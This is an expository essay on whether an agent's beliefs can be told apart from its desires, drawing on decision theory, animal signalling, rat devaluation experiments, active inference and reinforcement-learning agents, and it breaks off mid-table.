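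Knowing about a person's mistakes can also help. If we know that the player overlooked a bishop, we won't infer from the loss of her queen that she wanted to lose it. Many inference programs assume that people make only random errors, so they would misread a player who made the same blunder every week. Evans and colleagues did better by modelling particular biases, such as excessive impatience, and inferring them together with the person's preferences. Knowing part of the explanation for an agent's behaviour narrows down the rest, which is how an experimenter who sets an agent's goals can sometimes recover a world model from its policy. But someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people often agree in their judgments about one another because they share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

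An observer can also intervene. If he tells the player that a bishop threatens her queen and she then moves the queen, she probably just hadn't noticed the threat. We could test Anscombe's man at the pump in a similar way. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the player would respond to such a warning, and the degenerate accounts fit that response too. The observer could instead offer her £10 for a win. If the money changes only what she wants and she then plays differently, she can't have a planner that ignores rewards. But a defender of the reversed account can say that she regards the £10 as a penalty and, as usual, fails to avoid it. To rule this out, the observer must already know that she likes money.

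Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points "normative assumptions" and hope a few modest ones will be enough to infer the rest from data. Their theorem doesn't cover evidence from inside the agent. For instance, the set-point and table controllers have the same policy, but a technician who opens them will find a stored target in only one.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Some philosophers think that having beliefs and desires is just having certain preferences. If so, and if the applicant's preferences fit both accounts of her, there is no further fact about whether she is confident or unsure. Others hold that beliefs and desires cause preferences, so there is a fact that her choices do not reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inference to the best explanation seems to favour the causal view, because if a person's preferences look as though she combined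 a credence with a utility, perhaps she did. This gives an observer a reason to look for her actual credence, but it doesn't help him choose between 1/2 and 3/4.

Some kinds of non-uniqueness are harmless. Lyle Zynda pointed out that anyone who maximises expected utility also fits a theory with different degrees of belief and a different rule of choice. One rescaling in *Realism and representations in decision theory* replaces each probability P with *b* = 9P + 1, so the numbers run from 1 to 10. Adding up *b* × U − U instead of P × U then gives nine times the expected utility, and therefore the same choices. But *b* puts events in the same order of likelihood as P, so it may just be the same confidence on another scale, like a temperature in Fahrenheit. The applicant's two accounts differ in more than scale, because success is more likely than failure in only one of them.

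People who don't care what happens are a problem for the view that beliefs are nothing more than preferences. Eriksson and Hájek ask how Savage's definition would apply to someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. He would have no preference between bets, but he could still think rain was more likely than not. Financial traders also use probabilities they need not believe when they price some assets. These "risk-neutral" probabilities include an allowance for people's dislike of risk. One reader of Demski offers them as a case where different combinations of probability and utility explain the same behaviour. But a trader can use them and still have her own view of how likely a crash is.

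Direction of fit gives another reason to think that there is a fact about which account of the applicant is true. Suppose she has just learned that the employer will decide by tossing a fair coin. If she is 99 per cent sure of success, she has made a mistake and should change her mind. If she is extremely afraid of failing, the coin gives her no reason to be less afraid. So she has made a mistake on one account but not on the other, although her choices fit both.

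Evidence about what she has learned can therefore help separate her beliefs from her desires, provided she responds sensibly to what she learns. For an agent as simple as the table controller, which needs the same edits to correct for a faulty thermometer as to adopt a lower target, there may be nothing to separate belief from desire unless we appeal to what its owner intended.

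## Signals and animals in which fact and motive are joined or separate

Some animal signals, like the table controller, have no separate parts for information and goal. A hen's call brings her chicks to food, but it is hard to say whether the call reports that food is there or orders the chicks to come. David Lewis described the simplest version of this problem in *Convention* (1969), long before he wrote about desire and belief.

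### One bit about the herd and one about the hunter

In Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each state has a different correct act, and both players gain 1 if the receiver chooses it and nothing otherwise. Suppose a lookout on a hill can see whether a herd is on the east or the west bank of a river, and the two are equally likely. She raises a red or a white flag, and a hunter below has to go to the bank where the herd is.

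If the lookout raises a red flag for east and a white flag for west, and the hunter goes east on red and west on white, they always succeed. They would do just as well with the colours reversed. Lewis called these two arrangements signalling systems, and a player who alone departed from either would do worse. The game also has equilibria in which the lookout always raises the same flag and the hunter always goes to the same bank. They then succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

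The players don't need to agree on a code in advance. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a learning process in which the sender has an urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. They draw balls to decide what to do, then put them back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn, and after a failure they add nothing. As the proportions change, the players can arrive at a signalling system without any beliefs about each other. Natural selection can have the same effect. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) reports that in a standard model of evolution, a population playing this game almost always ends up with a signalling system if the two states are equally likely. If one state is more likely than the other, or there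 are more than two states, the population may get stuck with poor communication or none.

A signal that makes an event of probability *p* certain carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information about that event. Before the lookout raises the red flag, the probability that the herd is on the east bank is 1/2, and so is the probability that the hunter will go east. The flag therefore carries one bit about the herd and one bit about the hunter's act. These numbers don't determine whether the flag means "the herd is on the east bank" or "go east". Franke (2012), in *On Assertoric and Directive Signals and the Evolution of Dynamic Meaning*, notes that Lewis had already seen that such signals look like hybrids of the two.

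### The hen's food call

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argued that many animal signals are both descriptions and directions. She named them after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. Her account relies on a thing's "proper function", which is roughly what past things of its type did that explains why the type keeps being reproduced. A representation is directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents. It is descriptive if it can guide its users successfully, in the normal way, only when what it represents is the case.

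The hen's call meets both conditions. Its function is to bring the chicks to food, and they get fed only if there is food where she calls. The call makes a chick run to her, presumably without the chick first forming a belief that there is food there, recalling that it wants to eat and inferring that it should go.

Laitinen's argument that nothing can have both directions of fit does not apply to the hen's call, because the call reports one thing, that there is food, and directs another, that the chicks come. The call is wrong if there is no food, but if there is food and the chicks stay where they are, the mistake is theirs. Millikan also suggested that human intentions are pushmi-pullyu representations. When a woman decides to go to London on Friday, one representation might both direct her to go and let her plan around her absence. Laitinen's objection does apply here, because both directions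 of fit have the same content, that she goes to London on Friday.

Millikan thought a pushmi-pullyu representation was more primitive than a belief or a desire, not a combination of the two, because an animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal, and a pure direction only if it can combine it with facts. Beliefs and desires would then have evolved later, as specialised forms of a representation that both described the world and directed action.

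It isn't always clear which signals belong in this class. Millikan included the honeybee's dance, which shows other bees where nectar is and sends them there. But she mentioned in a note that bees do not respond to a dance for a place where they have previously found a large body of water. These bees seem to check the dance against other information, so the dance doesn't lead directly to flight.

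Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's idea, together with the core of her theory of representation, implies that every representation is pushmi-pullyu, including ordinary beliefs. If so, her definitions can't distinguish the hen's call from a belief, though we could still distinguish them by whether the animal has to combine the representation with another before it acts.

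The chick fails the test of independent change, because nobody could remove the call's instruction and leave the chick with only the information about food. A chick that has just eaten may ignore the call, so hunger can affect the response. But a state that only switches a response on or off falls short of a goal, because an animal could pursue a goal in different ways as its information changed.

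### How a report and a command come apart

Lewis suggested that a signal is a report if only the receiver has to deliberate, and a command if only the sender does. Huttegger applies this to California ground squirrels, which have one alarm call for aerial predators and another for predators on the ground. The squirrels sometimes use the "wrong" call, giving the ground call for a distant hawk and the aerial call for a ground predator that is already close. The calls make more sense if the ground call is a report of a slow threat, which leaves the others time to decide what to do, and the aerial call is a command to take cover from a fast one.

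Huttegger built a game in which deliberating, meaning any processing of information, even by a cell, affects the result. In one state, the players gain only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once, and in the other state only if they do the reverse. The game has 54 equilibria in which neither player chooses at random, but only two are strict, so that a player who changed strategy alone would do worse. In both, one signal is a command and the other a report. Every simulated population reached one of these two, each about half the time. When Huttegger relaxed the rules so that some failures to coordinate earned half the payoff, populations still reached each of the two best equilibria about 40 per cent of the time.

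Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that each signal in this game still carries full information about both the state and the act. Only the processing before and after the signal differs. He proposed a game with one sender and two receivers, who must do different things. Suppose one hunter has to drive the herd while the other waits in ambush, and their roles depend on which bank the herd is on. In one arrangement, the lookout shows both hunters the same flag, which means "east" or "west", and each knows his role for that bank. The flag shows where the herd is but not what a hunter who sees it will do. In another arrangement, one flag means "drive" and the other means "wait", and the lookout shows each hunter the flag for his role. A flag then determines what the hunter who sees it does, but it doesn't by itself show where the herd is, because she uses both flags whichever bank the herd is on.

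This separation appears only if we average over the two hunters. In either arrangement, a hunter who knows the code and knows that a flag is meant for him can work out from it both where the herd is and what he should do.

The separation is clearer when the right act depends on something only the receiver knows, as in half the states of a game Chen designed. Suppose there is again one hunter. On some days he has a spear and should go to the herd, and on others he has his small daughter with him and should keep away. The lookout can't see whether he has the spear or his daughter with him.

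| Herd | Hunter has | Right act |
|---|---|---|
| East bank | spear | go east |
| East bank | daughter | go west |
| West bank | spear | go west |
| West bank | daughter | go east |

If all four cases are equally likely, a red flag for "east" leaves only the first two. The flag carries one bit about the herd but none about the hunter's act, because he is still as likely to go west as east. To choose, he has to combine the flag with what he knows about his day. The numbers would be the same if his purpose varied instead, so that he wanted to find the herd on some days and avoid it on others. The same report would then serve opposite goals, as free combination requires.

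A lookout who could also see whether the hunter had his spear might use the red flag for "go east" instead. The flag would then leave only the first and last cases possible, so it would carry one bit about the act and none about the herd.

The separation is a matter of degree. If the hunter has his spear nine days in ten, a red flag for "east" makes it 90 per cent likely that he will go east, so it carries about half a bit of information about what he will do. A signal that is purely a report when receivers' circumstances vary widely becomes more like a command as those circumstances become more alike.

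In the other half of Chen's game, the sender's observation alone determines the right act. Each message has two parts. One can come to represent what the sender saw, while the other marks whether the receiver needs to consult the extra fact. Chen interprets the second part as marking the difference between "the door is closed" and "close the door". The two parts took on these separate roles in about a third of the simulations that ended with the players always acting correctly. Chen accepts that someone could interpret the second part as another report about the world.

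### Why an animal might store facts without a fixed use

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny explained why a similar separation might evolve within a single animal. A cockroach runs when it feels a puff of air, which may come from a lunging predator. Linking one cue to one response works well as long as the cue is reliable and running is nearly always best. But predators hide the signs of their presence and rivals bluff, so many animals do better if they use several cues to track important things. The best response may also vary. A monkey that knows where a leopard is could use this knowledge to decide where to drink, which way to travel or whether to keep quiet.

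Sterelny called an internal state "decoupled" if it tracks some feature of the world but its function isn't to produce one particular response. Decoupled states become more useful as the number of relevant facts grows. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 possible situations, but an animal can store just the ten facts and work out what to do, rather than have a separate response wired in for each situation. Working it out takes time and a larger brain, so a fast alarm call may still be the better way to escape a hawk.

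Sterelny did not assume that desires separate from responses for the same reasons, or at the same time, as beliefs do. He thought that an animal with a few basic needs could manage with drives such as thirst, without representing its goals. Millikan, by contrast, held that pure descriptions are useless without representations of goals to combine them with. If Sterelny is right, some animals have states much like beliefs but none much like desires.

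### Rats and spoiled food

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test that can show whether an animal is using a stored fact, and researchers have since applied it to artificial learners. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after they ate that food, so the rats came to dislike it. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever and counted presses, but gave no food. Pressing the lever had therefore never brought the rats food they disliked. If reward had only built a habit of pressing, their new dislike should at first have made no difference to how much they pressed.

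The rats pressed the lever less after learning that the food was followed by illness. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that this requires an animal to know that pressing produces the food and to be able to judge the food by its current needs and desires. On this interpretation, the rats' goal changed while their knowledge of the lever stayed the same. This is imperfect evidence that goals can change independently of knowledge, because the rats also learned something about the food, much as Hume's longing for a fruit ends when he learns that it tastes bad. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by letting rats eat their fill of the food before the test.

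Alternatively, the rats may avoid the lever because it reminds them of food they now dislike, without knowing that pressing it produces anything. Adams and Dickinson partly addressed this by giving the rats a second food that they didn't have to work for. Rats that had come to dislike the free food pressed more than rats that had come to dislike the earned food, so a general dislike of the box can't explain the result. But the rats got the earned food only when they were at the lever, so the lever may have reminded them of that food in particular. An experimenter could rule this out with a single lever that rats push left for one food and right for another.

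### What long practice does to rats and people

In experiments that Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less once they disliked the food, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Many psychologists infer that a goal-directed system controls pressing at first, and that with repetition a second system takes over, in which the sight of the lever triggers pressing directly. An overtrained rat would then resemble the table controller. The rat may still know what the lever does, but that knowledge would no longer control its pressing.

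As de Wit and colleagues point out, this kind of test measures only the balance between the systems. An animal may keep pressing because its habit is strong or because its goal-directed control is weak. Changing the amount of training is supposed to separate these explanations, since repetition should strengthen the habit. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported such an effect in 31 people, who pressed keys for two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days were less likely to stop working for that snack than those who had trained for one day.

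De Wit and colleagues tried five times to find such an effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a left or right pedal to avoid an electric shock to that wrist. Some practised twice with each cue and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student so. On average, responses to the cue for that wrist fell by 74 per cent, and responses to the other cue by 2 per cent. Long practice made no significant difference to this pattern.

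A second experiment used unpleasant noises instead of shocks, and its 72 participants practised 4, 48 or 96 times with each cue. When the experimenters removed one earpiece, responses to its cue fell by an average of 79 per cent. People who had practised 48 times adjusted slightly less well than those who had practised 4 times, but those who had practised 96 times did not, which is hard to explain if repetition builds habits. A third experiment trained 43 people to earn coins by pressing keys, with 160 repetitions for some cues and 32 for others. The experimenters then announced that some coins had become worthless and gave people one second to respond to each cue. Two further studies repeated Tricomi's experiment. Extensive training did not produce stronger habits in any of these experiments.

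The first two experiments are also evidence about knowledge and action. Every participant correctly reported which cue went with which response and outcome, yet some kept pressing for an outcome that the experimenters had removed. They may have acted from habit, caution or inattention.

These failures don't prove that practice has no effect on people. In the shock experiment, the data favoured the absence of an effect by less than two to one, and in the noise experiment they slightly favoured an effect. Even 96 repetitions are few compared with the number behind a habit like locking the front door. People in a laboratory also pay attention to what the experimenter has just told them. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a mobile game did make people less sensitive to a loss of value. But the people most engaged with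 the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, despite getting more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one version and 30 per cent from another, and they have not yet tested whether the task predicts everyday habits.

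### A sudden appetite for salt

In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge changed rats' goals in a different way. One lever slid out of the wall, with a sound, just before the experimenters squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Another lever came out before a squirt of sugar water. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that drained sodium from their bodies, a condition the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went to it at once and nibbled it, although no salt followed.

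This is better evidence than the spoiled food that motive can change independently of information, because the rats' motive reversed although they had learned nothing new about salt or the lever. If training had only attached a stored value of "bad" to the lever, the rats would have kept avoiding it until they tasted salt again and found it pleasant.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, published before this experiment, offers a rival explanation without beliefs and desires, in which a cue's pull depends on what the animal has learned about it, adjusted by the animal's current bodily state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that hunger affects the pull of a cue for food much as it affects the appeal of food itself. The lever might revive something of the salty taste, which now attracts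 the rat because its body lacks sodium. There is evidence that sodium loss changes the effect of the taste itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, which help control motivation, but raised it after sodium loss, with higher peaks than sugar had produced.

The rats' behaviour partly supports this rival explanation. Nibbling the lever had never produced salt, so they weren't doing it because they knew it would get them salt. The cue attracted them, as the hen's call attracts the chick, though the rats' attraction depended on their bodies lacking salt.

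But the rival explanation still needs some separation between information and motive. A lack of sodium makes salt attractive without making every unpleasant thing attractive, so the rat must have stored that this lever goes with salt in particular, not just with something bad. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds that sodium-depleted rats also do more of the actions they associate with salt, which is closer to using a known means to an end. The appetite for salt is inborn, however, and a rat that can reverse this motive without relearning anything may not be able to reverse others that way.

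## The proposal that goals are a kind of prediction

The rats that suddenly wanted salt seem to have stored a fact about a lever separately from whatever made salt attractive. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think brains don't need this separation, because a goal is just a prediction that the brain makes come true.

Predictive processing holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. When the signals differ from the prediction, the brain can reduce the mismatch by revising the prediction, as when a man who has mistaken a coat on a door for a burglar realizes it is a coat. It can also reduce the mismatch by acting to change the signals. Researchers call this second process active inference, and often use the same name for the whole framework. On this theory, to raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals it would get from the muscles and joints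 if the arm were already up, and reflexes move the arm until the signals match.

### A robot that shakes hands

A robot built to shake hands shows how one state could work as both a prediction and a goal. The robot starts with an expectation of how a handshake will go, and a single parameter sets how much it revises that expectation when it meets a real hand. At a low setting, the robot keeps its expectation and forces the person's hand to follow, while at a high setting it gives way and its handshake is limp.

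Suppose the robot expects the hand at a height of 100 centimetres and finds it at 90. If *k* is the parameter, then

new expectation = old expectation + *k* × (observed height − old expectation)

With *k* at 0.1, the expectation drops only to 99, and the robot pulls the hand up most of the way. With *k* at 0.9, the expectation drops to 91, and the hand hardly moves. The expectation works much like a desire in the first case and much like a belief in the second, though only *k* has changed. With *k* at 0.5, it is hard to say whether the expectation is a desire or a belief.

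Predictive processing explains this sort of parameter in terms of precision, which is how reliable the brain treats a prediction or a signal as being. Mathematically, precision is 1 divided by the variance. In the simplest models,

*k* = precision of signal / (precision of signal + precision of expectation)

so an expectation nine times as precise as the signal gives a *k* of 0.1. The theory allows precision to vary with the situation. A woman crossing her own bedroom in the dark relies on what she expects, but in a strange hotel she relies more on what she feels.

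If this is right, belief and desire differ only in degree. But precision alone doesn't turn a prediction into a desire. A patient with a tremor may be certain that her hand will shake and yet want it to stay still. Supporters of the theory have to explain why some confident predictions lead to action and others don't.

### Doing without desire

The philosopher Andy Clark defends the theory in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He accepts that people want things, but holds that their desires are webs of prior beliefs, or expectations held before the latest evidence comes in, and that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later and so expects to press. Lewis's theorem doesn't refute this view, because the theorem is about beliefs that something would be good, not predictions that it will happen.

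Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state can't be both a belief and a desire. Suppose a woman's hand is by her side and she wants it on a mug. In these models, her brain has to move it by giving high precision to the prediction that the hand is already on the mug. Giving a prediction more weight means giving the senses less, so she should lose track of her hand until it gets there. But people can correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it, which requires knowing where the hand is.

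A supporter could say that one level of the brain tracks the hand while a higher level predicts that the hand is on the mug. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not separate beliefs from desires, but they deny that this could be true of every level. If one state has to follow the hand while another stays fixed until the hand arrives, the theory again contains two states with different directions of fit.

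Yon and colleagues also point out that people with an addiction can crave a drug that they expect not to enjoy. This evidence is weaker, because the craving could be a prediction that they will take the drug, which is compatible with predicting that they won't enjoy it.

### The dark room

If brains only try to avoid prediction errors, it is unclear why people don't shut themselves in a dark, silent room and predict darkness and silence. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) adds that they could correctly predict a lack of food.

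The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an agent's states are in themselves from how surprising they are given the agent's model of the world. The surprise of an observation is −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *p* is the probability the model gives the observation. If a person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, each moment in the dark has a surprise of 4.6, however long the darkness lasts. If an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise is 0.01. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat might expect to spend long periods in a dark room.

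But a person who stays in the dark for a week has plenty of evidence that her surroundings are dark, and an ordinary belief would adjust. So the reply needs some expectations that don't change with the evidence, such as being fed and having a body temperature of about 37 degrees. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) call the predictions that take priority "first priors". A starving woman has to keep expecting a full stomach, against the evidence, until she eats, just as a desire persists when the world doesn't match it.

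In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) argued that the proposed solutions either don't fit how people behave or require impossible amounts of computation. He later added a problem about learning, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum illustrate with contaminated water in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to resist evidence, or a thirsty woman with nothing to drink would stop making it. Yet she ought to revise it when she learns that her tap water is contaminated. Her brain could store an exception for contaminated water, but it would need countless others too, whereas a Humean can say that she just stops wanting tap water.

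A supporter of first priors could answer that the woman has a fixed expectation that she will stay healthy, and that she drinks only when drinking seems likely to keep her healthy. This account is better, but it requires her to compare what would happen if she drank with what would happen if she didn't.

### Preferences as probabilities

In 2015 the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced a version of the theory that makes such comparisons. The agent gives each plan a score, called its expected free energy, and favours plans with low scores. In *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021), the score is the sum of a plan's risk and its ambiguity:

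G(*a*) = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ Q(*o* | *a*) × ln [Q(*o* | *a*) / Pref(*o*)], summed over observations *o*

ambiguity = Σ Q(*s* | *a*) × H(*s*), summed over states *s*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is a plan. Researchers in this field call it a policy, but it is usually a fixed sequence of actions, not a rule for every situation.
- *o* is something the agent might observe, such as feeling warm, and *s* is a state it can't observe directly, such as the boiler being on.
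- Q(*o* | *a*) and Q(*s* | *a*) are the probabilities that the agent gives to *o* and *s* if it follows the plan.
- Pref(*o*) is the preference distribution. Its values add up to 1 and are higher for observations that the agent prefers.
- H(*s*) is the entropy of the observations in state *s*, a measure of how uncertain the agent would be about what it will observe there. It equals −Σ P(*o* | *s*) × ln P(*o* | *s*), where P(*o* | *s*) is the probability of observing *o* in that state.

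Risk measures how far the distribution of observations the agent predicts differs from the distribution it prefers, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Ambiguity is high if the plan leads to states where observations are unreliable, such as a foggy road. Preferences appear only in Pref(*o*). Some versions, including the one in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), define preferences over states instead of observations.

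Suppose an agent's preference distribution gives warmth 0.9 and cold 0.1, and it has three plans with equal ambiguity. One always leads to warmth, one does so 90 per cent of the time, and one half the time. Their risks are:

always warm: 1 × ln(1/0.9) = 0.105

warm 90 per cent of the time: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0

warm half the time: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

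The agent therefore ranks a plan that keeps it warm 90 per cent of the time above a plan that always keeps it warm. Models of this kind usually give each plan a starting probability proportional to e^(−G). Here those probabilities are 0.40 for the 90 per cent plan, 0.36 for the always-warm plan and 0.24 for the half-and-half plan.

An agent that treated ln Pref(*o*) as a utility and maximised its expected value would choose differently:

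| Chance of warmth | Expected log-preference | Entropy of the outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

This agent would choose certain warmth, because −0.105 is the highest value in the second column. Risk equals minus the expected log-preference, minus the entropy of the outcome, so for a given expected log-preference, an active inference agent's risk is lower when the outcome is more uncertain. Coding goals as probabilities is therefore not just a relabelling of utilities. The unit of utility is arbitrary for a utility maximiser, but it affects what an active inference agent prefers. Doubling both log-preferences, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1, would raise the preferred chance of warmth from 0.9 to about 0.988 without changing the utility maximiser's choice.

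*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) questions whether a desired distribution is a good way to express preferences. Such a distribution suits someone who likes variety, but giving warmth a preferred probability of 0.9 implies wanting to be cold a tenth of the time, which most people who want to be warm don't. A modeller can avoid most of this problem by setting the probability close to 1.

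The formula has other limits. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) subtracts a further term for novelty, which favours plans that would help the agent learn how its environment works. It also notes that scoring a fixed sequence of actions leaves out how later actions should depend on what the agent sees. For example, a walker might plan to look at the sky and take an umbrella only if it is cloudy.

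### Whether the preferences are still beliefs

Junker and colleagues argue that the newer models contain desires, even though these are called beliefs. The agent stores its beliefs about the environment in two tables of probabilities and its preferred observations in a third. They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but finds only blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Its preferences are "beliefs" only in the technical sense that they form a probability distribution, and a distribution can have either direction of fit, depending on how the agent uses it.

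They report that Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reached a similar conclusion in 2022, identifying terms in the formula for expected free energy that function as desires. *Born to act* cites the same work while equating desire with prediction and treating value as a preference. The two sides largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether Pref(*o*) counts as a prediction. Calling it one would be odd in the warmth example, because an agent with only the always-warm plan predicts warmth with certainty, while its preference distribution still gives warmth a probability of 0.9.

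Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much the choice of preferences matters. Their simulated agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one, without knowing at first what their moves did. Some had "hard" preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one square, and others had "soft" preferences, which spread it over several. Half the agents also had a preferred position for each step along the way. Ten agents of each of the four kinds made 200 attempts each.

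All ten agents with hard preferences for every step reached the goal every time from the eighth attempt onwards. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes, but they learned more about the effects of their moves and eventually found all six routes. The experimenters could change the preferences without changing how the agents learned, which supports the view that goals and knowledge can be changed independently. But the agents' goals still affected what they learned, because an agent that always takes the same route learns little about the others.

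Knowledge and goals are harder to separate if the agent has to learn its preferences. Junker and colleagues describe 2021 simulations by Sajid and colleagues that updated preferences by the same rule as beliefs, so the agent came to prefer whatever it observed most often. In an environment with many obstacles, it learned to seek out obstacles. People don't seem to learn what they like this way, since they can dislike a dish after one bite and grow tired of one they eat every day. For preferences to change independently of beliefs, they need their own update rule.

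Friston's broader "free energy principle" holds that any system that maintains itself will at least appear to model its surroundings and minimise free energy. Some people take this to show that goals and rewards don't really exist. But if the principle is only that such systems can be described this way, it doesn't specify their mechanisms, some of which may be desires.

### Assuming success

Control as inference, a method from machine learning, also turns choice into a problem of probability, but it represents goals by adding a variable for success. The probability of success in state *s* with action *a* is e^*r*(*s*, *a*), where *r* is the reward. The agent then works out which actions are likely, assuming that it succeeds.

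Suppose warmth always counts as success and cold counts as success with probability 1/9, which keeps the earlier ratio of nine to one. The always-warm plan then succeeds with probability 1, the 90 per cent plan with probability 0.911 and the half-and-half plan with probability 0.556. If the plans were equally likely to begin with, the always-warm plan becomes the most probable once success is assumed. Control as inference therefore favours the always-warm plan, whereas active inference with a preferred probability of 0.9 does not.

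An agent that assumes it will succeed might infer that the world is more favorable than it is. If it has bought a lottery ticket, it could conclude that the ticket will win. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that researchers prevent this by holding the agent's model of how the world changes fixed, so that assuming success affects only its choice of actions. Without this restriction, the agent tends to take too many risks.

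Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference strictly separates an agent's model of the world from its goals, while active inference "contaminates" the model with them. An active inference agent uses the probabilities of observations in its model to represent what it prefers, so those probabilities can't also represent how likely the observations really are. In return, the agent seeks out useful information, whereas a control-as-inference agent explores only at random. The contamination is limited, because in the formula for expected free energy, Q is an ordinary forecast and only Pref assigns higher probability to what the agent wants.

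Researchers still describe the relationship in different ways. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) says that active inference makes a symmetry between beliefs and preferences part of what it is to be an agent. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classes active inference as a form of "control as inference" that needs no explicit reward function. The paper's model multiplies the probability of each observation in a given state by a separate term for how much the agent prefers that observation. Both terms are probabilities, but a programmer could still change the preferences without changing the rest of the model.

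## World models and objectives in reinforcement-learning agents

Programmers have often deliberately stored an agent's information separately from its goals. One example is the belief-desire-intention program, which is based on a theory of practical reasoning that the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. In this theory, beliefs and desires lead a person to form intentions, and intentions directly cause actions. Rao and others later turned the theory into a practical software design, as Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*.

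Suppose a delivery robot of this kind believes that the lift is broken and wants a parcel to be in room 12, so it forms the intention to take the stairs. A programmer can change the parcel's destination without changing the robot's belief about the lift. But these systems also store plans, which they treat as a special form of belief about how to bring about certain results. If the programmer now wants the robot to air the room and no plan has that result, the robot will do nothing, even if it believes that the window is shut and has an arm that could open it. So although the robot's knowledge of the facts is independent of its goals, it knows how to achieve only the goals for which someone wrote a plan.

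Zuppiroli and colleagues' formal vocabulary includes a way to record which beliefs motivated a desire, so a program can store beliefs and desires separately and still let beliefs produce desires. This design therefore doesn't commit anyone to the Humean theory of motivation.

### Three learners in one maze

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards instead of following plans that someone wrote. Some of these agents store information and goals separately, while others combine them in a single number.

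In an example maze, a left turn leads into a passage with food, worth 10, and a right turn leads into a passage with water, worth 4. Each reward comes one move after the turn. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one move later counts for 0.9 times as much, so turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 3.6.

A model-free learner stores only these totals, learned by trial and error. If the food becomes worthless, the learner still has a value of 9 stored for turning left, so it goes left. It also has a value of 10 stored for being in the left passage, and after each move it shifts the value it has just used halfway towards what it found. On its first trip it finds no reward and lowers the value of the passage to 5, but the value of turning left is still 9 because it turned left before it lowered the passage's value. Over the next three trips, the value of turning left falls to 6.75, 4.5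 and 2.8. The learner keeps going left until the fifth trip, when it goes right.

A planner stores a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a separate reward function. Once the reward function gives the food a value of 0, the planner calculates a value of 0 for left and 3.6 for right, and immediately switches to right. Adams and Dickinson gave rats the same test by spoiling their food.

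A successor-representation learner stores how often each turn leads to each place, counting later visits less, and separately stores how much each place is worth. Turning left scores 0.9 for the food and 0 for the water. The learner multiplies each score by the value of that place and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 9. If the food becomes worthless, the sum for left falls to 0 and the learner switches as fast as the planner.

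Now suppose the food keeps its value, but someone blocks the left passage and places each learner in front of the barrier to see it. The planner corrects one entry in its transition model and goes right. The successor learner still has a score of 0.9 for reaching the food after a left turn, because it revises that score only by making the turn again.

| Learner | What it stores | Food becomes worthless | Left passage is blocked |
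|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | a total for each turn | goes left until it relearns | goes left until it relearns |
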